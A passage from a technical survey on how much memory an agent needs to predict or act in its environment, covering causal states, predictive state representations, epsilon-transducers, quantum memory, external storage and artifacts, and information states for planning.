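Causal states and predictive state representations are two ways of compressing this matrix. Histories with identical rows agree on every test, so each distinct row is one causal state. A predictive state representation works on the columns instead. The rank of the matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. The tests that head such a set are the core tests. Every other column is a weighted sum of theirs, so the agent needs to keep only the predictions for the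 core tests. After it takes action a and observes o, it updates the prediction for each core test q by

P(q | h a o) = P(a o q | h) / P(a o | h),

where "a o q" is the test that begins with a and o and continues with q. The numerator and the denominator are both predictions that the agent could already compute before it acted.

Singh and colleagues give five core tests for the float-reset problem: reset at once and see 1, or first float one, two, three or four times and then reset and see 1. At the start, their predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. After a float, each of the first four takes the value that the next one had. The fifth becomes a weighted sum of all the old values, and the weights are always 0.0625, −0.0625, −0.75, 0.75 and 1. The first float therefore gives

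0.0625 − 0.03125 − 0.375 + 0.28125 + 0.375 = 0.3125,

which is the correct chance of seeing 1 after five floats in all.

The rank can never exceed the number of hidden states. Suppose a POMDP has k hidden states, and let b(s) be the belief after history h. The prediction for any test is then an average over the hidden states:

P(t | h) = Σₛ b(s) P(t | s).

Every row of the matrix is therefore a weighted sum of the same k rows, one for each hidden state, with the belief as the weights. The rank is therefore at most k, however many histories there are. Littman and colleagues had proved the same bound with a procedure that finds the tests. It extends tests one step at a time and keeps a new test only if its predictions from the k hidden states are not a weighted sum of the predictions of tests already kept. It stops with at most k tests, none longer than k steps.

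### The three descriptions compared

In the float-reset problem, the causal state is simply the number of floats since the last reset, or since the start if there has been no reset. For the first few causal states, the belief and the predictions are:

| Floats since reset | Belief over the five squares, left to right | Predictions for the five core tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 |
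| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125, 0.273 |

Here the three descriptions coincide, in that any column of the table determines the other two. This always happens when the rank equals the number of hidden states. The agent can then solve for its belief from the predictions, so two different beliefs never give the same predictions.

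Even then, the rank and the complexity measure different things. The rank counts how many numbers the agent keeps, while the complexity counts bits, and a single number can take any number of bits to write down. Suppose the agent resets with probability q at each step and otherwise floats. The chance that it has floated exactly n times since its last reset is q(1 − q)ⁿ, and the entropy of this distribution is H(q)/q, where H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability q. That is 2 bits if the agent resets half the time, 4.69 bits if it resets one time in ten, and 8.08 bits if it resets one time in a hundred. The demand grows without limit as resets become rarer, so the channel complexity is infinite although the rank is only five. (If the agent never resets at all, the demand drops to zero in the long run, because the agent is then equally likely to be on any square.)

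The infinite figure overstates the practical difficulty. After 20 floats, the chance of seeing 1 is about 0.206, close to its limit of 0.2. An agent that stops counting at 20 will never misjudge that chance by more than 0.006.

The rank can also be far larger than the number of bits an agent must store, which makes it a poor guide to that number. Singh and colleagues cite a register of k bits in which the agent sees only the leftmost bit and can flip that bit or rotate the register in either direction. With ten bits, there are 1,024 hidden states and a linear representation needs 1,024 core tests, yet an agent that knows the contents can store them in ten bits. If the agent can combine predictions with any function, not only weighted sums, 11 tests are enough. In the float-reset problem, two are enough, because the chance of seeing 1 now and the chance of seeing it after one more float together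 identify the place in the sequence.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that has infinitely many causal states but only one hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a fresh coin flip and the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. The agent's belief about the bit depends on the number of 1s minus the number of 0s it has read since the last replacement. Each value of this difference gives a different belief and different predictions, so each is its own causal state, although the rank is at most two. The tiger problem has much the same structure, with listening in place of leaving the bit alone. Predicting it perfectly under every action sequence requires tracking a difference of any size, but the best policy tracks only five values.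 A fixed policy can also reduce the number of states needed for prediction, by ruling out the long runs that produce larger differences.

Belief states can also differ in ways that no future observation could reveal. For example, suppose a box contains a coin, and the agent can either shake the box or look inside. Shaking tosses the coin out of sight. Looking shows the coin and then replaces it with a fresh one. If the agent looks at a fresh coin without shaking first, the box tosses the coin before showing it. The hidden state is "fresh", "heads" or "tails". After a look, the agent is certain that the coin is fresh, and after a shake, it gives heads and tails equal odds. Under both beliefs, the next look shows heads half the time, and everything after that is the same too. The environment therefore has one causal state, its matrix has rank one, and predicting it takes no memory. But an agent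 that tracks its belief has to remember whether it has shaken the coin since it last looked, which takes 1 bit if it shakes half the time.

To remove this waste, the agent has to merge beliefs. Merging hidden states that behave alike would not help, because the three hidden states all behave differently. A coin lying heads up always shows heads, one lying tails up always shows tails, and a fresh one may show either.

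*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) proves that one can start from any model whose states contain only information from the past, merge the states that give the same predictions, and always get the epsilon-transducer. This includes models whose states are beliefs over any choice of hidden states. The memory an agent uses to track beliefs therefore depends partly on how someone chose to model the environment, while the causal states depend only on what the agent could observe. The epsilon-transducer is the smallest model of this kind, although models that drop the restriction to past information, or that allow negative "probabilities", can be smaller.

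## Why is there more than one smallest memory?

The smallest memory for predicting an environment can be larger than the smallest memory for simulating it. For example, the environment in the previous section has one hidden bit, so a program can simulate it with two states by storing that bit. An agent that sees only the noisy readings needs infinitely many states to predict them perfectly.

### One interface, many models

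Rosas and colleagues define an agent's interface as the probabilities of all observation sequences, given each sequence of actions. The interface does not specify what produces the observations. Their title, *AI in a vat*, refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds a disembodied brain the same signals that a real world would, so the brain cannot tell the difference. Likewise, an agent cannot distinguish two environments with the same interface. Rosas and colleagues are concerned with the simulated environments in which developers test AI systems before release. A developer can use whichever model generates the right interface with the fewest computing resources, since the agent will behave the same way in every model that generates it.

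A model here has an internal state that, together with the current action, determines the probabilities of the observation and the next state. Every interface has at least one model, whose state is the whole history. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, a character in a Borges story who cannot forget anything. They call the opposite extreme "Sunef the prophet". This model draws the observations for every possible sequence of actions in advance, then outputs the ones that match the agent's actions.

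A model is predictive if its state contains no information about future observations that isn't already in the history. The history model is predictive, but the prophet is not. The smallest predictive model is the epsilon-transducer.

Without that restriction, a model only has to generate the interface, and its state may contain facts that the past does not reveal. In the noisy switch example from the section on passive observers, someone who knew the switch's present position would have 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the next reading, compared with at least 0.751 bits for someone who knew only the past readings.

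The epsilon-transducer also generates the interface, so the smallest generating model never has more states than it does. The predictive model with the fewest states also has the lowest entropy, but this isn't always true of generating models.

### Merging states

The natural way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they have the same joint probability of producing each observation and moving into each group of merged states. Suppose a simulation of the T-maze also tracks the hour of the day, which affects nothing the agent can observe. Every state then has 24 copies, and bisimulation merges them into one without changing the interface.

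If the original model is predictive, merging always leads to the epsilon-transducer. For other models, merging can stop too early, as it does for the box from the previous section, whose coin is "fresh", "heads" or "tails". No two of these states behave alike, so none can merge, but the fresh state is redundant because its predictions are the average of the other two. The model can drop it and move to heads or tails with equal probability instead.

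The canonical dimension detects this kind of redundancy. For a model with n states, take any sequence of actions and observations, and list the probability of those observations from each state if the agent takes those actions. This gives a vector of n numbers:

w = (P(observations | actions, state 1), …, P(observations | actions, state n)).

The canonical dimension is the size of the largest set of such vectors, over all sequences, in which no vector is a weighted sum of the others. It also equals the number of states left after removing every state whose predictions are a weighted sum of the remaining states' predictions. For the coin box, it is two. Bisimulation removes a state only when its predictions are identical to another's, so it can keep states whose predictions are a weighted sum of several others'.

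Rosas and colleagues state a theorem that if the canonical dimension equals a model's number of states, no model with fewer states generates the same interface. In the float-reset problem both numbers are five, so the five squares are the smallest generating model, although the problem has infinitely many causal states.

But the theorem needs another condition. The reduced coin box has two states and a canonical dimension of two, but one state is enough to generate its interface because every look is a fair coin flip. The dimension counts the difference between heads and tails even though no history makes one more likely than the other. The theorem holds when the agent's histories lead to enough different beliefs, which is the case when the rank of the system-dynamics matrix also equals the number of states.

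### Negative probabilities

Some interfaces have redundancy that no ordinary model can remove. Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies*, give an example in which someone keeps asking an agent one of two questions at random: "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?" If a question comes twice in a row, the agent must give the same answer, and if the question changes, it must answer at random. The questions play the part of actions here and the answers the part of observations. There are four causal states, one for each possible last exchange:

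| Last exchange | Chance of "yes" to hunger | Chance of "yes" to sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, yes | 1 | ½ |
| Hunger, no | 0 | ½ |
| Sheep, yes | ½ | 1 |
| Sheep, no | ½ | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so no states merge. But the last row equals the first plus the second minus the third. This also holds for longer sequences, since each exchange alone determines the next state. The canonical dimension is therefore three.

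No ordinary model has only three states, even if its states may contain information that the past does not reveal. After a "yes" to the hunger question, the model must be in a state that always gives "yes" to that question, and after a "no", in a state that always gives "no". No state can do both, so if there are only three states, at least one of these answers has a single state. That state must answer the sheep question at random, so one of the other two must always give "yes" about sheep and the other must always give "no". By the same reasoning, both of those states must answer the hunger question at random, which leaves no state for the other answer about hunger.

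A generalised transducer avoids this obstacle by allowing negative weights on states, as long as the weights add up to one. Such weights are called quasi-probabilities, and the model's probabilities for the answers are still never negative. In the example, the model drops "sheep, no" and represents it by weights of 1, 1 and −1 on the other three states. The chance of "yes" to the hunger question is then 1 + 0 − ½ = ½, and the chance of "yes" to the sheep question is ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, as required.

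With this freedom, standard linear algebra can always reduce a finite model to its canonical dimension. For ordinary models, Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest. The coin box can shrink further still, from two states to one, if the reduction also removes differences that no history brings out. The final size is then the rank of the system-dynamics matrix. The smallest models of four interfaces have these numbers of states:

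| Interface | Predictive model | Generating model | Generalised transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit with noisy readings | infinitely many | 2 | 2 |
| Float-reset problem | infinitely many | 5 | 5 |
| Two questions | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Coin box | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Efficiency against interpretability

A developer can run an ordinary model by drawing each next state at random, then inspect the sequence of states to see what happened in the simulated world. A generalised transducer can't be run this way, because its states can have probabilities such as −1. Rosas and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability: generalised transducers need the fewest states, but their states no longer describe anything that could happen.

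This trade-off depends on measuring efficiency by the number of states. A computer running the generalised transducer for the two questions has to store the current weights, which take four different values, one for each causal state. The transducer saves arithmetic by multiplying vectors of three numbers instead of four, but the computer still needs two bits to record which of the four values is current.

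Interpretability is also only partly lost. A predictive state representation can be just as small, and its numbers have a plain meaning as the chances of particular test results. For the two questions, one could store the two chances of "yes" and a constant 1. But this representation does not describe a hidden world moving from state to state.

Rosas and colleagues assume throughout that the model must reproduce the interface exactly. They suggest approximate models for future work, which could be much smaller where the exact predictive model is infinite.

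Someone investigating a bad outcome needs to run the model backwards to find where things went wrong. This works only if, given the next state, the previous state depends on no action except the one taken in between. The delay channel, in which each observation repeats the previous action, cannot run backwards as a model of the same kind, because in reverse each observation would come before the action that determines it. Rosas and colleagues show that an investigator can still work out probabilities for the earlier states from the complete record of actions and observations.

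### Quantum memory

An agent can always tell the states of a classical memory apart, but the states of a quantum memory can overlap, which means that no measurement distinguishes them with certainty. Overlapping states take less room to store.

Thompson and colleagues fit all four causal states of the two-question strategy into a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. The agent measures the qubit in one of two ways, depending on the question. If the question is the same as last time, the measurement is certain to repeat the last answer. If the question has changed, the result is random, and the measurement leaves the qubit in the state that represents the new answer. The quantum agent stores one qubit where a classical agent stores two bits, even though the questions and answers are classical messages.

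The smaller memory also takes less energy to run. Resetting one bit of memory at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to Thompson and colleagues, the least energy an agent needs per answer, in units of kT ln 2, is

(entropy of a blank answer) + (bits the memory keeps about the latest exchange) − (entropy of the answer, given the question).

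A blank answer is a random bit, so the classical agent needs 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 units and the quantum agent needs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either agent could collect a long list of questions before answering any of them, it would need only half a unit per answer. Because they must answer each question at once, the classical agent needs 1.5 more units than that and the quantum agent needs 0.5 more.

This saving is possible when no questions can tell two causal states apart with certainty. The latest exchange must also carry some information about which of the two states the agent is in. For example, an agent whose last exchange was "hunger, yes" and one whose last exchange was "sheep, yes" can both answer "yes" to either question. In a delay channel, by contrast, the next observation always reveals the state, so quantum memory has no advantage. Thompson and colleagues also describe a particle moving on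 a ring, where the energy saving grows without limit as the agent tracks the particle's position more precisely. All these results are theoretical limits, and they compare quantum agents only with classical agents whose memory is a function of the past.

Quantum memory also has a lower bound. Kechrimparis and colleagues prove that any agent, classical or quantum, must store at least the mutual information between the past and the future outputs, given the future inputs. This quantity is the excess entropy for a process with inputs. For the two-question strategy, it is 0.5 bits, because the memory determines the next answer only when the question repeats.

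They also find that quantum memory can reverse which of two strategies is more complex. In their example, two agents imitate particle detectors, and a particle arrives at random in 80% of time steps. One detector reports each arrival a step late. The other reports at once but misses half the particles, and after each detection it can detect nothing for one step. The memory each agent needs, in bits, is:

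| Detector | Classical memory | Quantum memory |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Noisy | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The noisy detector is harder to imitate than the delayed one with classical memory, but easier with quantum memory. At this rate of arrivals, the order reverses whenever the chance of missing a particle is between about 0.3 and 0.68. A ranking of strategies by complexity therefore depends on the kind of memory used.

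### Splitting a model into parts

An environment made of separate parts can have very many states even though each part is simple. Ten delay channels side by side, each with its own action and observation, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint causal states. An agent that tracks each channel separately deals with two states for each channel, or 20 in all. For each action and observation, a full table of transitions between the joint states has over a million entries, while ten separate tables have 40 in total.

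Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, work out when such a division is possible. The parts need not be independent, and the output of one can be an input to another. Boyd and colleagues prove that joining the epsilon-transducers of the parts gives the epsilon-transducer of the whole. (This requires that each part can still receive every input that would tell its states apart. If an upstream part never sends a certain signal, states that differ only in their response to it become redundant.)

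To find the parts from data, Boyd and colleagues' method tests which signals could be the inputs of which others. It measures how much past outputs reveal about future inputs, beyond what past inputs reveal. The total over time, which they call acausality, must be zero if the signals have been correctly assigned as inputs and outputs. In a delay channel with random actions, treating the observations as inputs and the actions as outputs gives 1 bit per step, because each action reveals the next observation. The method splits off one part at a time until none can be divided further. It needs the joint probabilities of long sequences, which may be impractical to compute, and it excludes feedback loops between parts. Boyd and colleagues report no experiments.

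Factoring reduces the number of states to track, but not the number of bits. Ten two-state parts take up to ten bits of memory, as do their 1,024 joint states. Tracking the parts separately can take more memory than tracking them jointly. If an agent always sends the same random action to all ten channels, a joint memory needs one bit, while ten separate memories each store a copy of that bit, for a total of ten bits. Whether trained networks represent separate parts separately is an empirical question.

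### The minimum for an agent acting in real time

An agent that has to act as events unfold can use only its history. It can't use the two-state model of the hidden bit, because it never learns what the bit is. It could store a guess, but its predictions also depend on how confident it should be in that guess. A simulator can use the two-state model because it chooses the bit itself.

For an agent with classical memory that must predict perfectly under every sequence of actions, the relevant minimum is therefore the epsilon-transducer. Rosas and colleagues describe it as the unique smallest model that an agent could compute in real time. They add that the beliefs of any optimal predictor must eventually reach this model as the agent refines them, but this is true only if the agent merges all beliefs that give the same predictions. An agent in the coin box that remembers whether it has shaken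 the coin predicts just as well as one that doesn't, and the theorem doesn't require it to discard that memory.

If an agent only has to earn as much reward as possible, the causal states are always enough, but the agent may need far fewer distinctions than they make, as in the tiger problem.

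## Can the agent's behaviour reduce the memory it needs?

The epsilon-transducer predicts an environment under every sequence of actions, but an agent needs predictions only for the sequences it might carry out. An agent can also act so that its surroundings store information it would otherwise have to remember.

### Three things to predict

Baltieri and colleagues separate three things that a model of an interaction can predict: the environment's responses to actions, the agent's responses to observations, and the joint process, which is the stream of actions and observations that the two produce together. Each has its own rule for when two histories h and h′ are equivalent. If A stands for the future actions and O for the future observations, the rules are:

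- Environment: P(O | A, h) = P(O | A, h′) for every A. The environment will respond in the same way after both histories, whatever the agent does.
- Agent: P(A | O, h) = P(A | O, h′) for every O. The agent will respond in the same way, whatever it observes. (Each action still depends only on observations the agent has already made.)
- Joint process: P(A, O | h) = P(A, O | h′). The interaction will continue in the same way.

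The environment rule defines the causal states of the epsilon-transducer, and the agent rule defines those of the agent's strategy. The joint process has no inputs, so its causal states form an ordinary epsilon-machine.

### A controller that never holds for long

Baltieri and colleagues apply these rules to their environment with one hidden bit and noisy readings, where the agent can either "reset" the bit at random or "hold" it as it is. Suppose the reading is wrong 10% of the time. After a reset and a reading of 1, the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the bit is 1. If it then holds and reads 1 again, the belief becomes

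(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988.

A third 1 in a row raises it to 0.729 / 0.730 ≈ 0.999. Each further 1 multiplies the odds by nine, so the belief keeps changing. If the belief is p and the agent holds again, the next reading is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. This probability is 0.820 after one 1, 0.890 after two and 0.899 after three, so the three beliefs correspond to different causal states. A run of holds can be any length, so the environment has infinitely many causal states.

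Now let a controller with three internal states, or modes, choose the actions. In the reset mode, it resets the bit and moves to the first-hold mode, whatever it reads. In the first-hold mode, it holds. If it then reads 0, it goes back to the reset mode, and if it reads 1, it moves to the second-hold mode, holds once more and then goes back. The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so only six beliefs can occur. In the reset mode the belief makes no difference, because the next action replaces the bit. That leaves five causal states for the joint process:

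| Controller's mode | Belief that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | makes no difference | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| First hold | 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.200 |
| First hold | 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| Second hold | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.164 |
| Second hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.036 |

Predicting the joint process takes 2.06 bits of memory, the entropy of the last column. The controller has only three causal states and needs 1.52 bits. It ignores the reading that follows a reset, which affects what the environment is likely to do next but not how the controller will respond.

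The three counts (infinitely many, three and five) have no simple relation. Baltieri and colleagues prove that, under some extra conditions, the number of causal states in the joint process is at most the environment's number times the agent's. Here that product is infinite, so the bound gives no finite limit.

### What the smaller model leaves out

A clearer relation appears if the environment model covers only actions the agent might take. Baltieri and colleagues call this a support-restricted model. It gives the usual predictions for any action with positive probability given the history so far. For any other action, it outputs a failure symbol and then stays in a failure state permanently.

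They prove that the joint causal state determines the state of this restricted model. The reason is that

P(o | a, h) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h).

Both quantities on the right are the same for any two histories in the same joint causal state, so the distribution of the next observation o is also the same after any action a that the agent might take. The action and observation then lead both histories to the same new joint state, so the argument applies again at each later step. The restricted model therefore has at most as many states as the joint process, plus a failure state. In the example, the restricted model has six states. The same argument works for a model of the agent restricted to observations that the environment might produce.

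When P(a | h) is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the joint process contains no information about what would have happened if the agent had taken action a. Suppose the controller is in the reset mode after reading three 1s. If it held the bit instead of resetting it, the next reading would be 1 with probability 0.899. If it had just read two 0s, that probability would be only 0.110. The joint model puts both histories in the same state, so it can't distinguish them. A model learned only from an agent's own behaviour may therefore predict that behaviour perfectly and still be useless for judging whether a different policy would be better.

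The size of the joint model is also very sensitive to rare actions. If the controller holds one time in a thousand in the reset mode, and stays in that mode when it does, runs of holds can be of any length, so the joint process has infinitely many causal states. The memory needed for perfect prediction rises from 2.06 to about 2.8 bits, because the belief in the reset mode now matters. But the extra memory improves predictions by less than 0.001 bits per step. For a trained agent that explores at random, the exact joint model may therefore be far larger than a useful approximate one.

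### Storing information in the world

If the corridor of the T-maze were wide enough for the agent to walk along either wall, it could keep to the left after a blue start and to the right after a red one. Its position would then hold the bit that determines which way to turn at the junction, so the agent would need no internal memory.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, gave a learning agent memory bits that it could set, clear and observe. In one task, a cart travels back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but can't see whether it is loaded. It can solve the task with a policy that uses only the current observation and one external bit. However, only the cart can change the bit, and if we count the bit as part of the cart, the memory demand is the same as before.

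Storing information this way also requires extra time steps or extra actions. If changing a bit is a separate action, the agent loses a time step whenever it writes. If it can write and move at once, each move needs a version for every possible setting of the memory, so with four moves and three bits the agent has 32 actions to learn about.

*Tracking Information Flow through the Environment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2004) describes an experiment that measured external memory in bits. An agent moved on an infinite grid and could sense only the direction of a signal source. It started at the source in a randomly chosen internal state. The experimenters reset its memory after 15 steps, and after 30 they measured the mutual information between its initial and current internal states. Controllers evolved for this task recovered part of the lost information. For example, a controller might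 walk north from one internal state and east from another, so that the direction of the source later reveals which state it started in.

Klyubin and colleagues also evolved pairs of agents in which a sender pushed a box and a receiver later sensed the box's position. The sender conveyed at most one bit to the receiver when it started at a random position in an 11-by-11 square. It conveyed more when it always started at the source, because the box's final position then depended less on where the sender started.

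Theorists know how much internal memory external storage can replace when an agent has to visit every junction in a network of n junctions that all look the same. According to Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, an agent without markers needs memory proportional to log n bits. If it can drop pebbles and pick them up again, a fixed amount of memory is enough for networks of any size, as long as the number of pebbles is proportional to log log n. For 2⁶⁴ junctions, log₂ n is 64 and log₂ log₂ n is 6, though the actual requirements also involve constant factors.

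A pebble's position among m junctions can record up to log₂ m bits. The agent first uses its small memory to walk through part of the network. It arranges a few pebbles along this walk to record more than it could hold internally, then uses that larger memory to plan a longer walk. It repeats this process, and each round multiplies the available memory by a constant factor, so about log log n rounds are enough. But the agent has to walk to the pebbles to read or change a record.

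The trade-off between memory and pebbles is abrupt. An agent with only (log n)^(1−ε) bits of internal memory, for any fixed ε above zero, needs about log log n pebbles, as many as it would need with a constant amount of memory.

### Artifacts

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that benefit from external information without explicit instruction to store or use it. The paper defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made another particular observation earlier. For instance, if a reader sees a folded page, that page must once have been unfolded.

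Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns a history H that contains m observations, including an artifact o and the earlier observation o′ that it guarantees. Deleting o′ gives a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′) + I(next observation; o′ | H′).

The last term is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which makes o′ certain. The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation as well as the longer one.

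This shortens the list of observations but doesn't reduce the number of bits, because an efficient code for the full history would already use no bits for an observation that the rest of the history makes certain. The proof also assumes that the artifact reveals when o′ occurred, whereas the definition requires only that o′ occurred at some point.

An artifact may also be unrelated to what the agent needs to remember. In the T-maze, the junction is an artifact of the corridor, because the agent always sees a corridor square before reaching it. But the agent still has to remember the colour of the starting square.

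### Navigating with and without a path

To test whether artifacts help learning agents, Martin and colleagues built a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each with its own faint pattern of random pixels. The agent sees a 24 by 24 pixel image of the nine cells around it, but the image doesn't show its position, the walls or the goal. It earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal and then returns to the start. In some versions, the image also shows a path or a set of landmarks.

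Martin and colleagues trained a simple linear learner with 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights for each action, and neural networks with two or three layers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 units. They ran each combination with 30 random seeds. They concluded that an agent had externalised memory if a one-sided statistical test at the 0.05 level showed that it did at least as well with an artifact as a larger agent of the same design did without one.

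The linear learners reached the goal this many times on average:

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
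| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The shortest path had by far the largest effect. With the path in view, an agent with 16 weights did about as well as one with 400 weights and no path. Agents also benefited from a random path, so they can benefit without following a line to the goal, perhaps because the line makes different places easier to tell apart.

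The evidence is weaker for the landmarks and for the trail, which is the only artifact the agent creates itself. With either one, an agent with 256 weights did better than an agent with 400 weights and no path. But the 256-weight agent also did better than the 400-weight agent when neither had a path, so part of the apparent saving doesn't come from the artifacts. Compared with the 256-weight agent with no path, the gains from the landmarks and the trail are only about 1.4 times their standard errors. The trail met the test only at 256 weights.

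Among the neural networks, Martin and colleagues found two cases of externalised memory with the slightly longer path, two with landmarks, one with the random path and none with the misleading path. They did not test networks on the fading trail, because the standard training method, which reuses old experience, failed to learn in an environment that kept changing.

### Do parameters measure memory?

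Martin and colleagues measure an agent's capacity by its number of learnable parameters, following Tamborski (2025). Tamborski's *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* studies how agents should divide limited memory between a model of the world and planning with that model. In a 2026 talk with the same title as their own paper, Martin says "When we say memory, we mean capacity" and argues that the weights count as memory because learning records experience in them.

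That is a different quantity from memory demand. The agents in these experiments choose each action from the current observation alone. Their weights change as they learn but don't record what has happened in the current attempt. In the T-maze, such an agent would have to guess which way to turn, no matter how many weights it had, even though one bit of internal state is enough to choose correctly.

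In the grid, the weights mostly store a map. Without a visible path, the agent has to learn to recognise each cell's pattern and which way to go from there. When the shortest path is visible, the agent can choose a good direction from a few pixels, so the path replaces knowledge it would otherwise have built up over many attempts. The number of weights overstates the size of this knowledge. A complete plan, with one of four moves for each of 169 cells, takes at most 338 bits, whereas the largest linear learner has 2,304 weights, each of which takes many bits to store.

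For the linear learners, the number of weights also determines how much of the image the agent sees. With 16 weights it sees only the central 4 by 4 pixels, and with 576 it sees the whole image, so the comparison does not separate the effect of capacity from the effect of seeing more. The neural networks avoid this problem because they all see the whole image, but the effect is smaller for them. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer reached the goal 4,313 times with the shortest path visible, compared with 4,179 times for one with 32 units per layer and no visible path. That difference is smaller than its standard error.

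In arguing for external memory, Martin also assumes that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, so the environment must supply whatever the agent lacks. But a visible path may just make the task easier. The experiments show that changing the environment can greatly reduce the number of parameters an agent needs to learn a task, but not how many bits of its history the agent has stored outside itself.

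### When the environment can change the record

Information stored outside the agent can be altered. If something moves the agent to the opposite wall in one T-maze run out of ten, its position correctly predicts the reward at most 90% of the time. An agent that knows this rate can allow for it, but an agent may have no way to find out that its records have changed.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) consider the extreme case, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's entire memory. They give the agent unlimited computing power and ask whether it could detect a forgery. An agent with a deterministic policy sometimes can, because a record containing an action that its policy would not have produced must be false.

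But the environment can also make changes that pass this check. It can let the record grow for a while, erase the most recent part, alter the last remaining observation and continue from there. Every action in the record is still one the agent would have chosen, so the agent doesn't notice the change, and the environment can do this indefinitely.

A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that it wouldn't protect every agent. Agents that maximise reward or predictive accuracy can become predictable enough for the environment to forge a record of the right length. An agent that seeks only knowledge is harder to imitate, and they argue that the environment could deceive it only a finite number of times. They don't give full proofs of these claims about clocks.

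They prove that unreliable memory can make a deterministic agent do worse than one that acts at random. In their example, the environment records the agent's second action. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes a different action. If the agent repeats the recorded action, the environment gives no reward and resets the agent's memory to what it was before the second action. A deterministic agent with the same memory makes the same choice, so it repeats that action forever and earns nothing. With two actions available, an agent that flips a coin earns 0.5 per step on average.

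An agent with one bit of memory that the environment could not alter would do even better. It could use the bit to record that it had already taken the second action, then switch to the other action and earn 1 at every later step. External storage can therefore be a poor substitute for even one bit of protected internal memory.

People are vulnerable to this kind of interference too. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, asked 72 students to type lists of about 20 spoken words into a computer file, which they could consult when recalling the words later. On the fourth list, the experimenters secretly added a word while the students were busy with another task. All 72 wrote it down as one of the words, although some gave it a confidence of zero. Their average confidence that they had heard the added word was 79% when it was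 in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first. Across both groups, average confidence in the real words in the final list was 89%.

Relying on an external record can also weaken a person's own memory. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* found that people copied patterns faster when they relied more on looking back at the original, but generally remembered less about them afterwards. *Let it go* reports that people who had come to trust external reminders performed worse when the reminders unexpectedly disappeared. They may have stored less themselves or come to depend on the reminders to prompt their recall.

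## How much must be remembered to act well?

Earning reward can take far less memory than predicting everything, because much of what an agent observes may have no effect on its reward. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at each step, and the agent earns 1 by pressing the button of the same colour. It sees the lamp before it presses, so it needs no memory. Now add a flickering light that follows the even process. Predicting the light takes about 0.918 bits of memory, because the agent must track whether the current run of flashes is even or odd, but it still needs no memory to press the right button. Adding more lights increases only the memory needed for prediction, which reaches about 92 bits with 100 independent lights of this kind.

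Acting well can also take more memory than predicting observations. In a T-maze where each run ends at the turn, without showing the agent whether it chose correctly, nothing the agent sees after the first square depends on the starting colour. The agent can therefore forget the colour and still predict its observations, but it needs that one bit to turn correctly. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) states the general principle that a state can be sufficient for predicting observations but not for control, because it may omit differences that affect only the reward. This is why the construction of causal states had to count the reward as part of the observation.

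### Information states

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define what a summary of the history must preserve for planning. A summary Z is an information state if, for any next action, it gives

- the same expected reward as the full history does;
- the same probabilities for the next value of Z as the full history does.

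The second condition concerns only the summary, not the next observation. In the example above, the lamp's colour is an information state even though it carries no information about the flickering light.

An agent can plan with an information state by working backwards from the last step. The value of each summary z is

V(z) = maxₐ ( E[reward | z, a] + E[V(next z) | z, a] ),

where E stands for an expected value and V is zero after the last step. Subramanian and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does as well as any policy based on the full history.

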